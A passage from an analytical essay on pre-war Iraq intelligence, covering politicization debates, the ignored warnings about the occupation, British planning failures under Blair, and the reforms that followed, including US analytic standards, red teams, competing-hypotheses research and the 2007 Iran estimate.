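The best evidence for this finding comes from INR, the State Department bureau that dissented on Iraq's nuclear program. A former head of INR told the commission that policymakers had never pressed for the "right" answer. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* reports that Carl Ford, who led the bureau before the war, had discussed with senior officials the possibility that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear program. So an agency could disagree and tell the administration that it did.

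The commission also collected evidence that points the other way. Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's weapons center, described managers who rewarded judgments that fit the consensus and discouraged those that didn't. The commission believed that some analysts expected dissenting conclusions to be unwelcome. The national intelligence officer for the Near East spoke of a "zeitgeist", shaped partly by analysts' growing belief that war was coming. But this atmosphere was not unique to Iraq. In an April 2004 survey, 17 percent of WINPAC's analysts said that some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views, compared with 23 percent across the CIA's analytical directorate.

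The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had split over the same question of pressure in 2004, though it was otherwise unanimous about the intelligence failures, the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel* reported. The committee found no evidence that officials had tried to coerce analysts, and Republicans stressed that no analyst had claimed to be pressured. Three Democrats, John Rockefeller, Carl Levin and Richard Durbin, argued in an additional view attached to the report that officials had applied pressure through their public statements before the NIE and by "repetitively tasking" analysts to revise their judgments. Rockefeller thought the committee had defined pressure too narrowly and pointed to a "cascade of ominous statements", according to PBS (2004).

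Both sides were partly describing the same behavior. The commission heard that senior officials had questioned analysts repeatedly, and it considered this legitimate, even when officials asked because they disliked an answer. The commission was partly right, since leaders should ask hard questions. But if they question only the answers they dislike, they can bias the analysis without anyone asking for a false statement. Analysts then recheck every reassuring judgment and find its weak points, while the weak points of alarming judgments go unnoticed.

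### The 2008 report on public statements

The three Democrats thought the central issue was how officials had used the intelligence, according to CNN (2004). The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence answered that question in June 2008 in *Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials Were Substantiated* (2008), where it compared officials' speeches with the intelligence available at the time.

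Rockefeller, who by then chaired the committee, said in the Congressional Record that the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was unsubstantiated, contradicted or nonexistent. The Senate Democratic Caucus said that statements about a nuclear program did not convey how much the agencies disagreed. Time reported that officials had also falsely presented Iraq and al-Qaida as a single threat.

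The committee approved the report by 10 votes to 5 (Senate Democratic Caucus, *Senate Intelligence Committee Unveils Final Phase II Reports On Prewar Iraq Intelligence*, 2008). Only eight members were Democrats, so at least two Republicans voted for it. Critics such as the conservative blog Power Line replied that the committee had found most of the administration's claims substantiated, and that leading Democrats with access to the same intelligence, including Rockefeller, had made similar claims.

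The critics have a point, because much of what officials said matched the agencies' mistaken judgments. The 2008 report is good evidence that leaders left out doubts when they spoke in public, but it can't show whether their speeches affected what analysts wrote, which was the question the two parties fought over in 2004.

### Rovner and Pillar on indirect pressure

Rovner distinguishes direct politicization, in which officials bully analysts, from indirect politicization, in which they signal what they want and the consequences of supplying it or not. He argues that indirect politicization began in the summer of 2002. Until then, leaders had tolerated careful and conflicting assessments. Once they needed to win over a skeptical public, caution became inconvenient, and the estimates for policymakers grew firmer even though there was little new information.

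This timing explains the loss of caveats better than it explains the judgments. The CIA's view of the tubes and the agencies' judgment that Iraq was making biological agents both dated from 2001, before the White House asked for a public paper. The higher chemical estimate also did not come only from politics, since it drew on the truck sightings of spring 2002.

Paul Pillar was the US national intelligence officer for the Near East from 2000 to 2005, the post held by the official who described the "zeitgeist" to the commission. That official also said that the atmosphere had not dictated the judgments, and that he did not see how analysts could have reached different ones. In a 2006 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Pillar argued that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He wrote that analysts knew which conclusions it would welcome, and that people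 unconsciously lean toward what their superiors want to hear. Leaders also kept asking about the same few subjects. If agencies search mainly for links between Iraq and terrorists, they will accumulate reports of such links, and together those reports will mislead even if each one is accurate.

If Pillar is right, Ellen Laipson was justified in objecting that the commission had asked analysts too narrow a question. But unconscious influence leaves almost no evidence, so his argument is hard to prove or refute. Lord Hutton came closest to giving it official support. He cleared the government of knowingly using false intelligence, but could not rule out that Blair's wish for a strong dossier had "subconsciously influenced" Scarlett and his colleagues. Chilcot found no evidence that Downing Street improperly influenced the text.

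Rovner's argument about what happened after publication is stronger. Once an agency has published a judgment, changing it means publicly admitting an error. Rovner uses this to explain why neither American nor British intelligence seriously reconsidered its main assumptions after the inspectors returned to Iraq.

The CIA's conduct after the war also supports him. An analyst told the WMD Commission that managers were slow to give up on Curveball because they worried how it would look to the "Seventh Floor", where the agency's leaders work, and "downtown". But an agency can still revise a judgment it has committed to, as the CIA eventually did over Iraq's mapping software.

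The evidence best supports the view that analysts mostly believed what they wrote, for reasons that had little to do with the White House or Downing Street, and that leaders' public campaigns then removed the caveats and made the judgments harder to withdraw.

### Why better analysis would not have been enough

Weak analysis was only part of the problem, so better training and more red teams might not have been enough. Some of the analysis was good. In its March 2002 paper, the JIC was frank about how little it knew, and Jones's staff drew the distinction between "shows" and "indicates" that a training course would teach. The public document kept neither the JIC's frankness nor that distinction.

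A public commitment can also stop good reasoning from correcting a claim later. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that a country has hidden weapons, and each search has a 40 percent chance of missing them if they exist. After two empty searches, the analyst is only 39 percent sure and would change a private paper. But if the government has published the claim, a retraction might be so embarrassing that the agency waits until it is 90 percent sure the claim is wrong. That takes four empty searches, even though the analyst's method is the same.

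The remedy has to cover how the analysis is summarized and made public. One step is to finish the confidential assessment before anyone drafts a public version. This would have prevented the confusion over the American White Paper, though the White House would have had to wait. Another is to keep the assessors' names off documents that argue for a policy. Butler and Chilcot both recommended separating assessment from advocacy, and Butler called it a mistake to publicize the JIC's authorship of the dossier.

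Separating the JIC from a prime minister's public case would not be enough, because nobody who knows the intelligence would then check claims like those in Blair's foreword. Assessors could compare each factual claim with their own judgments and send the leader a written list of differences before publication. They should not have a veto, since an elected leader is entitled to argue for a policy. With such a list, Blair would have had to remove "beyond doubt" or keep it knowing that his intelligence committee disagreed. Specialists on each subject should see the list first, because the JIC's senior members read the phrase and did not object.

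When leaders publish an assessment, they could also set a date for a new one and assign it to people who did not sign the first. Jones's chemical weapons expert would have been a good candidate in January 2003. An AI developer that has announced a release date or told customers that its model is safe has made the same kind of commitment, and it will find the next unwelcome test result just as awkward. Scheduling a reassessment in advance lets officials reopen the question without first admitting they were wrong. But it would also give critics a date on which to demand a retreat, so governments close to war are unlikely to volunteer for a reassessment.

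## Warnings about the occupation that arrived and were set aside

Warnings about what would follow an invasion mostly reached leaders intact, unlike the doubts about Iraq's weapons, which weakened or disappeared on the way. In these warnings, analysts judged the danger to be greater than their government assumed, much as AI testers do when they find that a model is riskier than executives expect.

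### What the January 2003 papers predicted

Two months before the invasion, American intelligence agencies completed two joint papers on Iraq after Saddam. The National Intelligence Council's *Principal Challenges in Post-Saddam Iraq* (2003) covered Iraq's internal politics and security. Its companion, *Regional Consequences of Regime Change in Iraq*, covered the neighboring states and terrorism.

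According to the first paper, the State Department's director of policy planning requested it. But Paul Pillar, who supervised both papers, wrote in *Sometimes the CIA is Right*, published in The National Interest, that he had started them himself in 2002 because the administration was clearly going to war. The State Department agreed to be listed as the customer, which gave the project "cover of sorts". Three outside experts reviewed *Principal Challenges* in draft, a step the council had skipped for the October weapons estimate.

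The analysts saw "a significant chance that domestic groups would engage in violent conflict" unless an occupying force prevented it. Sunni Arabs stood to lose their privileged position, the Shia majority would want power in proportion to its numbers, and people who had suffered under Saddam would take revenge on those who had served him. Building a democracy would be slow and probably turbulent. Economic recovery might require something like the Marshall Plan, the American aid program for Europe after the Second World War.

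They also predicted how Iraqis' attitudes to foreign troops would change. In the first weeks, most people would care about order, food and shelter, and would put up with whoever provided them. Later they would expect the occupiers to hand over power, "however much they had been welcomed as liberators". Most would reject an indefinite occupation with a foreign officer in charge. American leaders' prediction that Iraqis would greet the troops warmly was compatible with this forecast, because the analysts were more worried about the months that followed.

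The Senate Democratic Caucus's *Report Comes Out On "Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Postwar Iraq"* (2007) quotes the agencies' judgment that al-Qaida would probably see a chance to step up its attacks. The agencies also said that former members of Saddam's regime could join with terrorists or fight a guerrilla war of their own. They expected Iran to try to shape the new Iraq, and thought some Iranian officials might use their contacts among Kurds and Shia to stir up opposition to the Americans. They suggested that Iran might behave more constructively if it were guaranteed a role in negotiations on Iraq's future.

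*Principal Challenges* left one large gap by making no projections about the policies of an occupying force, so it did not examine what would happen if the Americans dissolved the Iraqi army, as they did in May 2003. Leaders learned what could go wrong in Iraq, but not how likely those problems were under their own plan.

### Who received the papers, and what the Senate found

The Associated Press (2007) reported that scores of officials in the White House, the national security agencies, the diplomatic service and Congress received the papers. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush was told twice of Iraq challenges* describes an 81-page distribution list that included Stephen Hadley, then the deputy national security adviser. The list doesn't show who read the papers. But in May 2007, when a reporter asked about the warnings, President Bush said he had received many, "some of which happened, some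 of which didn't happen", and had weighed the risks against the rewards.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its 229-page report on the assessments of post-war Iraq the next day. Two Republicans, Olympia Snowe and Chuck Hagel, joined the Democrats in a 10–5 vote to release it. John Rockefeller, the chairman, said the agencies had given the administration "plenty of warning". Many people have since treated the report as an official finding that the agencies were right.

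The committee made no such finding. Pillar pointed out that the only evaluative comments were in separate statements by members of each party, who disagreed even on whether to print the list of recipients. The Nation quotes Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat on the committee, as saying the report should have concluded that the assessments were generally of high quality and that policymakers had failed to act on them. The case for the assessments' accuracy therefore comes from individual senators, journalists and Pillar, who was judging his own work.

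### General Shinseki's estimate

The analysts thought an occupying force might prevent Iraqis from fighting one another, so an obvious question was how large that force had to be. Senator Carl Levin asked General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee on February 25, 2003. Shinseki said he would have to rely on the commanders in the field for exact numbers, but thought the occupation would probably need "something on the order of several hundred thousand soldiers". Shinseki, who had commanded peacekeepers in Bosnia, mentioned Iraq's size and ethnic tensions.

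Two days later Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, told the House Budget Committee that such estimates were "wildly off the mark". He found it hard to imagine that keeping order would take more troops than winning the war. He also argued that Iraq, unlike Bosnia, had no record of ethnic militias fighting one another.

Wolfowitz's first argument was weak, because a small, fast army can defeat a government but keeping order takes soldiers in every town. His second was serious, although the intelligence agencies had judged only a month earlier that Iraqis might well fight one another once Saddam's regime was gone. Wolfowitz was entitled to disagree with them, but he and Shinseki spoke to different committees on different days, and neither had to show a calculation that the other could check.

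Shinseki's estimate was a rough answer to a question at a hearing, and later events do not prove that his number would have been enough. A larger force might have prevented some violence, but it might also have deepened the resentment of occupiers that the January paper described. But he was not alone in expecting a heavy commitment. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had suggested that Iraq would need a significant, long-term American troop presence, according to The New Republic's *Intelligence Failure*. Feinstein wrote that decisions on troop numbers had "flatly ignored" the intelligence.

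### What British ministers knew

Chilcot's Iraq Inquiry found that the British government had underestimated the consequences of the invasion "despite explicit warnings". Some of the clearest came from the prime minister, Tony Blair. On January 15, 2003, he told the heads of the armed forces that the main issue was the aftermath and that the coalition had to prevent "anarchy and internecine fighting". Nine days later he told Bush that internecine fighting was the biggest risk they faced. The inquiry's *Planning and preparation for a post-Saddam Hussein Iraq, January to March 2003* records both remarks and quotes a warning that if Western control seemed to be becoming "quasi-permanent", it might arouse opposition, probably encouraged by neighbors like Iran. Blair had also been told that military action would increase the threat from al-Qaida to Britain.

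The British plan did not reflect these warnings. The Iraq Inquiry's *Planning and preparation for a post-Saddam Hussein Iraq, mid-2001 to January 2003* reports that ministers, senior officials and the military all recognized that the period after the fighting would probably decide whether the operation succeeded. Yet they assumed that Britain could quickly reduce its forces and send very few civilians. When the invasion began, Chilcot said, British policy depended on a well-run American operation, with UN authorization, in "a relatively benign security environment".

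Ministers relied on American plans they knew were inadequate, but they had an excuse, because they had little influence over those plans. Britain did control its own commitments, yet it took responsibility for four provinces in the southeast without a formal ministerial decision and without making sure it had the means to keep them secure.

The inquiry identified eleven decisions before the invasion that a cabinet committee or a small group of ministers should have discussed, using advice agreed by senior officials from different departments. Chilcot gave the example of Blair's confirmation in mid-March 2003 that Iraq had committed further breaches of its UN obligations, a judgment on which the legal case for war depended. The Better Government Initiative's *The Chilcot Report* (2016) notes that Blair did this without seeking advice and that the letter recording the decision was "perfunctory".

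Daniel Thornton of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, explains that such a discussion lets ministers challenge a decision and gives their departments a chance to advise them. The advice may matter as much as the challenge, because to brief a minister on the occupation, someone in the department must read the warnings and work out what they mean for its own plans. Foster (2016), in *Chilcot Iraq report*, recounts that without such meetings, departments failed to share vital advice on the aftermath. The office that organizes cabinet committees was also short of staff. An official quoted in *2016 Chilcot Iraq War Report Extracts* said that the Treasury had kept it on "a very tight leash".

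More meetings would not necessarily have changed the policy. When the full cabinet approved the invasion on March 17, 2003, British troops were already waiting to attack, and refusing would have been extremely difficult. To affect the policy, a committee would have had to discuss the occupation months earlier, while ministers could still change the size of the British force or make their support conditional on a better American plan.

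### Why agreeing with a warning was not enough

Blair had understood the warning about internal fighting well enough to repeat it to Bush. But he made no minister clearly responsible for planning the occupation, so nobody in the government had the job of reducing the risk or explaining why it remained. In Washington, nobody was waiting for the answer to Pillar's question because no senior official had asked it.

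The invasion could also go ahead whether or not anyone had prepared for the aftermath. Nobody needed a statement that the occupation plan was adequate, but Britain's military and civil service wanted a clear statement that the war would be lawful, and Lord Goldsmith, the attorney general, had to provide it. On March 7 he had written only that a "reasonable case" could be made that the war would be lawful without a new UN resolution. When they pressed him for more clarity, he advised that the "better view" was that it would be lawful.

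Goldsmith's advice also shows the weakness of such a requirement. With troops ready and the invasion date close, he gave the answer the government needed. A required approval can force someone to address a question, but it won't ensure a candid answer if everyone knows which answer will let the plan proceed.

A minister who thought the analysts' warning was probably wrong could still have seen that Britain should prepare for serious fighting. Suppose a reserve of troops and civilian administrators costs £1 billion and would save £10 billion if serious fighting broke out. The reserve is worth paying for if the chance of fighting is above 10 percent. But to see this, someone had to ask what the plan would cost if its assumption of a benign environment failed.

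A fuller warning might have led Colin Powell to drop Curveball's story, but it would have done little to help Blair. His government needed a minister responsible for the risk, a plan for what Britain would do if Iraqis began fighting one another, and a date by which ministers had to accept that plan or change the policy. Meeting these requirements takes time. A minister responsible for a risk also has a reason to report that it is under control, so somebody else should check those reports.

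### The hindsight objection

Christopher Bond, the senior Republican on the Senate committee, complained that its report distorted what policymakers had received by selectively highlighting the findings that later seemed important. His concern was reasonable, because analysts who list enough dangers will be right about some, and readers remember the correct ones after a disaster.

The charge is hard to sustain against *Principal Challenges*, which puts the danger of internal violence and the difficulty of building a democracy in its Key Judgments, on the first page of analysis. But the January papers also contained more hopeful judgments, several of which did not hold up.

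| Hopeful judgment, January 2003 | What happened |
|---|---|
| The relative weakness of political Islam would help democracy | Religious Shia parties won the elections of 2005 |
| Oil production could rise from 2.4 to 3.1 million barrels a day within three months, if the facilities escaped serious damage and administrative problems were solved | It took years to reach that level |
| The police and regular army were less tainted by Saddam's rule and could help to keep order | The Americans dissolved the army, so nobody can say |
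| The worldwide terrorist threat would rise and then decline within three to five years | It had not declined by May 2007, just over four years later |

The judgment about the police and army agreed with American plans. Douglas Feith, then the Pentagon's policy chief, writes in his notes to *Final Preparations for War and its Aftermath*, a chapter of *War and Decision*, that the military's planners also expected to use the Iraqi police. Feith was defending his own record, but his example suggests that the planners did not reject everything the analysts believed. A hopeful judgment was easier for them to use because it did not require more troops.

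Some of the analysts' judgments would have looked right under almost any outcome. They described political Islam as weak, but the Los Angeles Times reports that they also thought it could take root among the Shia if the economy recovered slowly and foreign troops stayed long. That may well have been the best available view. But a forecast that something "could" happen isn't disproved if it doesn't happen, so counting such forecasts as successes overstates the analysts' accuracy.

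A fair test of the analysts' accuracy needs every forecast they made before the war, including the forgotten ones, with a probability for each. If they gave twenty events a 70 percent chance, about fourteen should have happened. The test also needs their warnings about other interventions, particularly those that went well. Suppose that 40 percent of occupations lead to serious internal fighting and that analysts warn of it before 90 percent of those. If they also warn before 60 percent of the occupations that stay calm, a warning should raise a leader's estimate only from 40 to 50 percent. If they warn before just 15 percent of the calm ones, it should raise the estimate to 80 percent. The Senate committee did not assess the agencies' accuracy even on Iraq, so its report doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

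Without such a record, it is hard to say how much the January papers should have counted against invading at all. Pillar thinks they support the view that the war was always "a fool's errand" rather than a good idea badly carried out. But the analysts had written that an occupying force might prevent the violence, so better preparation might have made a difference.

It is much harder to defend the British planning by saying its flaws were clear only in hindsight. In January 2003, before the invasion, Blair named internecine fighting as the biggest risk. His government still based its plan on a benign environment, which would have been a mistake even if Iraq had stayed calm.

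## Reforms after Iraq and whether they work

The United States and Britain both changed their procedures after the Iraq failures. Most of the new rules govern how analysts reason and write, and far fewer apply to the leaders who read their work.

### What American law now requires

In December 2004, before the WMD Commission had finished its work, Congress passed the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which put a new Director of National Intelligence above the CIA and the other agencies. Section 1017 requires the director to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct alternative analysis, or red teaming, "as appropriate". Managers could have ordered this kind of analysis in 2002 but saw no need for it. Someone now has the job of asking whether it is needed, but that person may share their colleagues' assumptions.

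Section 1019 creates an officer for analytic integrity, who may not help write any assessment. This officer regularly reviews finished assessments on chosen subjects, checking whether analysts described how reliable their sources were, expressed uncertainty properly, separated evidence from assumptions and considered alternatives. The Act, as amended up to December 2025, also requires a yearly survey of intelligence staff about objectivity. Under section 1020, analysts can take complaints about bias or politicization to a designated official. That official can counsel them, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries, but the Act does not let the official change an assessment.

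The detailed rules are in Intelligence Community Directive 203, which dates from 2007. The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and covers all the agencies' analysis. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 NIE among the estimates that stated levels of confidence without explaining them. Several of the directive's requirements match specific faults in the NIE.

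| What analysts should do | What this could have changed in October 2002 |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of their sources and explain which ones matter most | Readers would have learned that the mobile factories depended almost entirely on one man, whom the Americans could not question |
| State the assumptions an argument depends on, and what follows if they are wrong | The CIA and DIA would have had to admit that they had no case for a restarted nuclear program without the tubes |
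| Assess plausible alternatives and name signs that would change the judgment | Analysts would have had to decide in advance what an empty search would mean |
| Explain how a judgment differs from earlier ones, and why | Readers would have seen how little new evidence lay behind the higher chemical estimate |

The directive also defines probability words. "Likely" means a chance of 55 to 80 percent, and "roughly even chance" means 45 to 55 percent. The NIE stated the inference from trucks to renewed chemical production as a fact, but at the probability of about 53 percent in the earlier illustration, it would have counted as a roughly even chance.

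Analysts must also keep likelihood separate from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is. Someone who has examined a coin carefully can be highly confident that it has an even chance of landing heads. Readers of the NIE could easily have confused the two.

These rules govern only what agencies write. Even if an agency followed all of them, a president could still tell the public that there was no doubt.

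### Checking sources before approving an estimate

In March 2005 the WMD Commission praised a recent National Intelligence Estimate for which officials had carefully checked the information about sources before including it, but found that such efforts were not yet widespread. By 2007 the National Intelligence Council required this check. According to the opening pages of its estimates from that year, the heads of the agencies that collect intelligence must submit formal assessments of their sources' strengths, weaknesses and credibility.

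This rule directly addresses the Curveball failure. The head of DIA would have had to state in writing whether the agency could vouch for Curveball, and an honest answer would have been that nobody had checked. The same review might have caught the Iraqi major whom DIA had already declared a fabricator. But such a review can only bring out doubts that someone already has or show that nobody has looked, so it won't expose a skilled liar whom everyone trusts.

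The commission also wanted finished assessments to cite their sources, with links to the original reports where security allowed. Some analysts feared that readers would do their own analysis instead of relying on theirs. The commission replied that readers should be able to question analysts' judgments and analysts should be able to defend them.

### Contrarian groups and their limits

The WMD Commission encouraged the agencies to set up formal groups to argue against prevailing views, and wrote that such groups "must be licensed to be troublesome". It added that they must take truly contrarian positions, not just a harder line. It had in mind the Team B exercise of 1976, in which outside experts reviewed the CIA's work on Soviet forces and concluded that the agency had underestimated the threat. A Team B for Iraq might have concluded that Saddam had even more weapons than the NIE claimed.

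CIA director William Colby had proposed a permanent challenger after American intelligence failed to foresee the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. The CIA's article *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* recounts that the initiative produced neither an office nor a written procedure. The initiative helped inspire the Red Cell, a CIA group created after September 11 to write speculative papers that sometimes contradict the conventional view. The commission found the group especially valuable on Libya, but the reasons remain classified.

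Even so, the commission advised against relying on one office for dissent. It warned that colleagues would learn to discount an office that always disagreed, good analysts would avoid working there, and the office would develop biases of its own. It preferred to assign red team work to different people case by case.

The commission also called red teams "at best, an incomplete solution", because a red team usually attacks a finished judgment, after analysts have decided what each piece of evidence means. CIA analysts, for example, had dismissed the match between Iraq's tubes and its rockets as a cover story. A red team that accepted this reading would have found little wrong with the rest of the argument. The commission therefore wanted every analyst to weigh alternative explanations from the start.

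### Britain after Butler and Chilcot

Butler's committee recommended that the JIC's chairman be someone demonstrably beyond influence, and so probably in his last post. A chairman who expects no further promotion risks less by telling a prime minister that "beyond doubt" overstates the intelligence. The government also created a Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis to oversee analysts' methods and training, and SIS strengthened its checks on its own reports.

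Other changes concerned ministers. The UK government describes the National Security Council, a cabinet committee set up in 2010, as the most significant change since the period Chilcot examined. In a reply about Chilcot's lessons, the government called it "inconceivable" that Britain could now make a premeditated decision to send combat troops without a full discussion in the council. It said ministers would have papers from all the relevant departments and written legal advice, and officials would record the decision.

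The government's assurance depends on the prime minister choosing to hold such a discussion. The Better Government Initiative, a group of former senior officials, wanted a stronger guarantee. Civil Service World's *Iraq inquiry chair Sir John Chilcot calls on senior civil servants* reports that the group proposed letting officials inform Parliament when ministers bypassed their colleagues on major decisions. Sir Jeremy Heywood, then head of the civil service, rejected the idea.

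The most detailed British guidance is the Ministry of Defence's *The Good Operation* (2018), a handbook for people who plan military operations. It includes a ten-part "Chilcot Checklist", with questions such as whether anyone outside has tested the plan's assumptions, and a one-page guide to "reasonable challenge". Under the guide, leaders should invite challenge, never sideline people who offer it, and explain their reasoning if they reject it. Brian Jones's superiors did not do the last of these, since they relied on a report he could not read.

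The handbook's advice to challengers is more worrying. It recommends courtesy, a well-chosen moment and "a gently probing conversation or email" over a confrontation. This is sensible for most office disagreements, but the CIA group chief's email about Curveball was gentle too, and it did not stop Powell from using Curveball's story. The handbook should have added that challengers must not weaken their objections to be polite.

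### Sincere dissenters and assigned ones

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has long studied how disagreement affects groups. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that compared sincere dissent with role-played dissent. Each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments that the researchers had written but attributed to three other people. Two of them agreed with the participant that compensation should be low. In some groups the third, person B, also agreed. In others B argued for a high sum, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases, so only the participants' belief about B's sincerity differed.

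Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mainly prompted them to think of more support for the view they already held, and did less than the sincere dissenter to make them consider other views. A second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether it helped to know the devil's advocate's real opinion. In one version the advocate really held the assigned view, in another the advocate held the opposite view, and in a third the advocate's opinion was unknown. The researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions participants proposed, and the sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate.

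Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending. She also noted that a single challenger frees others to speak, even if the challenger is wrong. This effect could have mattered at the Energy Department, which before the war was reluctant to deny that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

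Assigned dissent can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, who criticizes the plan, and others used dialectic inquiry, which sets the plan against a rival built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer. Both methods are formal dissent, so this result doesn't show how either compares with ordinary discussion.

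These experiments measured thoughts, solutions and plans. They did not test whether an organization would give up a belief it had been committed to for a decade. They still support looking for people who really disagree before asking someone to pretend. Such people existed in the disputes over the tubes, Curveball and the British dossier, and their superiors only had to listen to them. But hardly anyone inside the agencies doubted that Iraq had some weapons, so leaders would have had to bring in a sincere skeptic from outside or settle for an assigned one.

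There is less evidence on how well red teams work in organizations. The *Red Teaming Handbook* (2024), from the Ministry of Defence's think tank, the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, presents red teaming as a practical answer to flaws in human thinking. It explains the method but does not test whether red teams improve estimates. The commission praised the CIA's Red Cell, but outsiders cannot check whether the praise was deserved.

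### Competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to protect analysts from confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what they already believe. The analyst draws a table with the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis, and takes account of how credible the item is. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is the most likely. A simplified table for the aluminum tubes could look like this:

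| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Same dimensions as a rocket Iraq had declared | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Walls thicker than in known centrifuge designs | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Tighter tolerances than a rocket seemed to need | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Very strong alloy | Consistent | Consistent |

The table has two marks against centrifuges and one against rockets, so it favors rockets. But an analyst who thinks the rocket is a cover story will change the first mark against centrifuges to "consistent". If the analyst also thinks that Iraq would machine the walls thinner, the second mark changes too. That leaves no marks against centrifuges and one against rockets, so the table now favors centrifuges. The table lets a colleague see and challenge these choices, but it can't stop an analyst from making them.

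The method also discourages analysts from considering how pieces of evidence depend on one another, as *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) mentions. Five of Curveball's reports could have filled five rows and counted five times against the hypothesis that Iraq had no mobile factories.

Mandeep Dhami, David Mandel and their colleagues had earlier tested the technique in a randomized trial with 50 intelligence analysts. They trained half the analysts to use it and gave everyone the same problem, with four hypotheses and 12 pieces of evidence. The trained analysts were no more accurate than the others, and their reasoning was less consistent. Further analysis suggested that the training may have increased their errors. But 80 percent of the untrained analysts arranged the evidence in a similar table on their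 own, and most of the trained ones ignored the instruction to count only evidence against a hypothesis. The trial is therefore good evidence that the training added little, but not that organizing evidence is useless.

Other tests point the same way.

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal trial by Maegherman and colleagues | 191 law students | Trained and untrained students both looked mainly for evidence that could clear a suspect; training made no difference |
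| Layout experiment by Dhami and colleagues | 161 university students and staff | Heuer's layout did not reduce confirmation bias; putting the hypotheses in rows did |
| Study of analysts by Dhami and colleagues | 62 Dutch military analysts | Most showed no confirmation bias and responded to changes in how credible the evidence was |

Martha Whitesmith, a British intelligence researcher, tested the version taught to British analysts and also found that it did not reduce confirmation bias.

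The result for the Dutch analysts is encouraging, but it does not show that the Iraq analysts needed no help. The Dutch analysts solved short, artificial problems in which they had no stake, whereas the Iraq analysts had been surprised in 1991, and some had defended their view of the tubes for more than a year.

Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that agencies should stop assuming that an imperfect technique is better than nothing. They want outside scientists to test techniques in rigorous experiments, and agencies to test the promising ones again in practice. This is good advice, because a technique that doesn't improve accuracy still takes time and may persuade readers that bias has been dealt with.

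### Can reviewers tell a good assessment from a bad one?

The 2004 Act relies on officials to review assessments, so it matters whether two reviewers would agree about the same assessment. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested this using an adapted version of the official scoring guide for Directive 203. They recruited 15 people with experience of marking essays, all with or working toward research degrees in the humanities. After two hours of training, each person scored the same 64 reports on invented intelligence problems.

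The researchers measured reliability on a scale from 0, where differences in scores come entirely from the reviewers, to 1, where they come entirely from differences between the reports.

| Reviewers whose scores are averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.61 |
| 15 | 0.90 |

A single reviewer's score therefore depended more on the reviewer than on the report. Averaging several reviewers' scores helps because harsh and lenient scores partly cancel out. Reviewers agreed least on the standard for visual material. Dropping that standard raised the reliability of three reviewers' scores to 0.76, about the same gain as doubling the number of reviewers. Marcoci and colleagues advise using at least three reviewers.

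The reviewers were not intelligence professionals, who might agree with each other more, but real assessments are harder to judge than invented ones. An AI company that asks one person to grade a risk report should expect a similar problem.

Reviewers can also agree about a report that is wrong. The whole system of standards depends on high-scoring reports reaching more accurate conclusions, but the study did not test whether they do. A well-written report in 2002 would probably still have concluded that Iraq had weapons, but with less certainty.

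### The 2007 estimate on Iran

In December 2007 the agencies published the Key Judgments of a new NIE on Iran's nuclear program. In 2005 they had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons, and in October 2007 President Bush had linked the prospect of a nuclear-armed Iran to a third world war. The new estimate opened with the high-confidence judgment that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in the fall of 2003. Like the doubts about Iraq's weapons, this implied that the danger was lower than leaders had been telling the public.

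The published text shows the effect of the reforms. It explained its probability words and confidence levels before giving any judgments, and a table compared its main conclusions with those of 2005. The Key Judgments stated that the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that Iran had halted the entire program. The conclusions changed largely because of new intelligence, and officials said a red team had examined whether Iran had planted it.

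Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, had said weeks earlier that he did not expect to publish Key Judgments as a rule. His deputy said the agencies needed to correct the record because they had made many public statements based on the 2005 assessment. Bush gave a different reason in his memoir, *Decision Points*, writing that he had expected the findings to leak. The unwelcome judgment reached both the president and the public, and Bush wrote that it limited his military options.

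But the summary was misleading again, this time because it made the danger look smaller, whereas the Key Judgments on Iraq had made it look more certain than it was. Many readers took the opening sentence to mean that the danger had passed. A footnote explained that "nuclear weapons program" meant work on weapon design and secret work on uranium. The term excluded the uranium enrichment that Iran had declared, which continued and was arguably the harder part of making a bomb. McConnell told senators in February 2008 that he would have worded the summary differently.

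The main judgment has held up fairly well. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003, and that only some activities continued afterwards.

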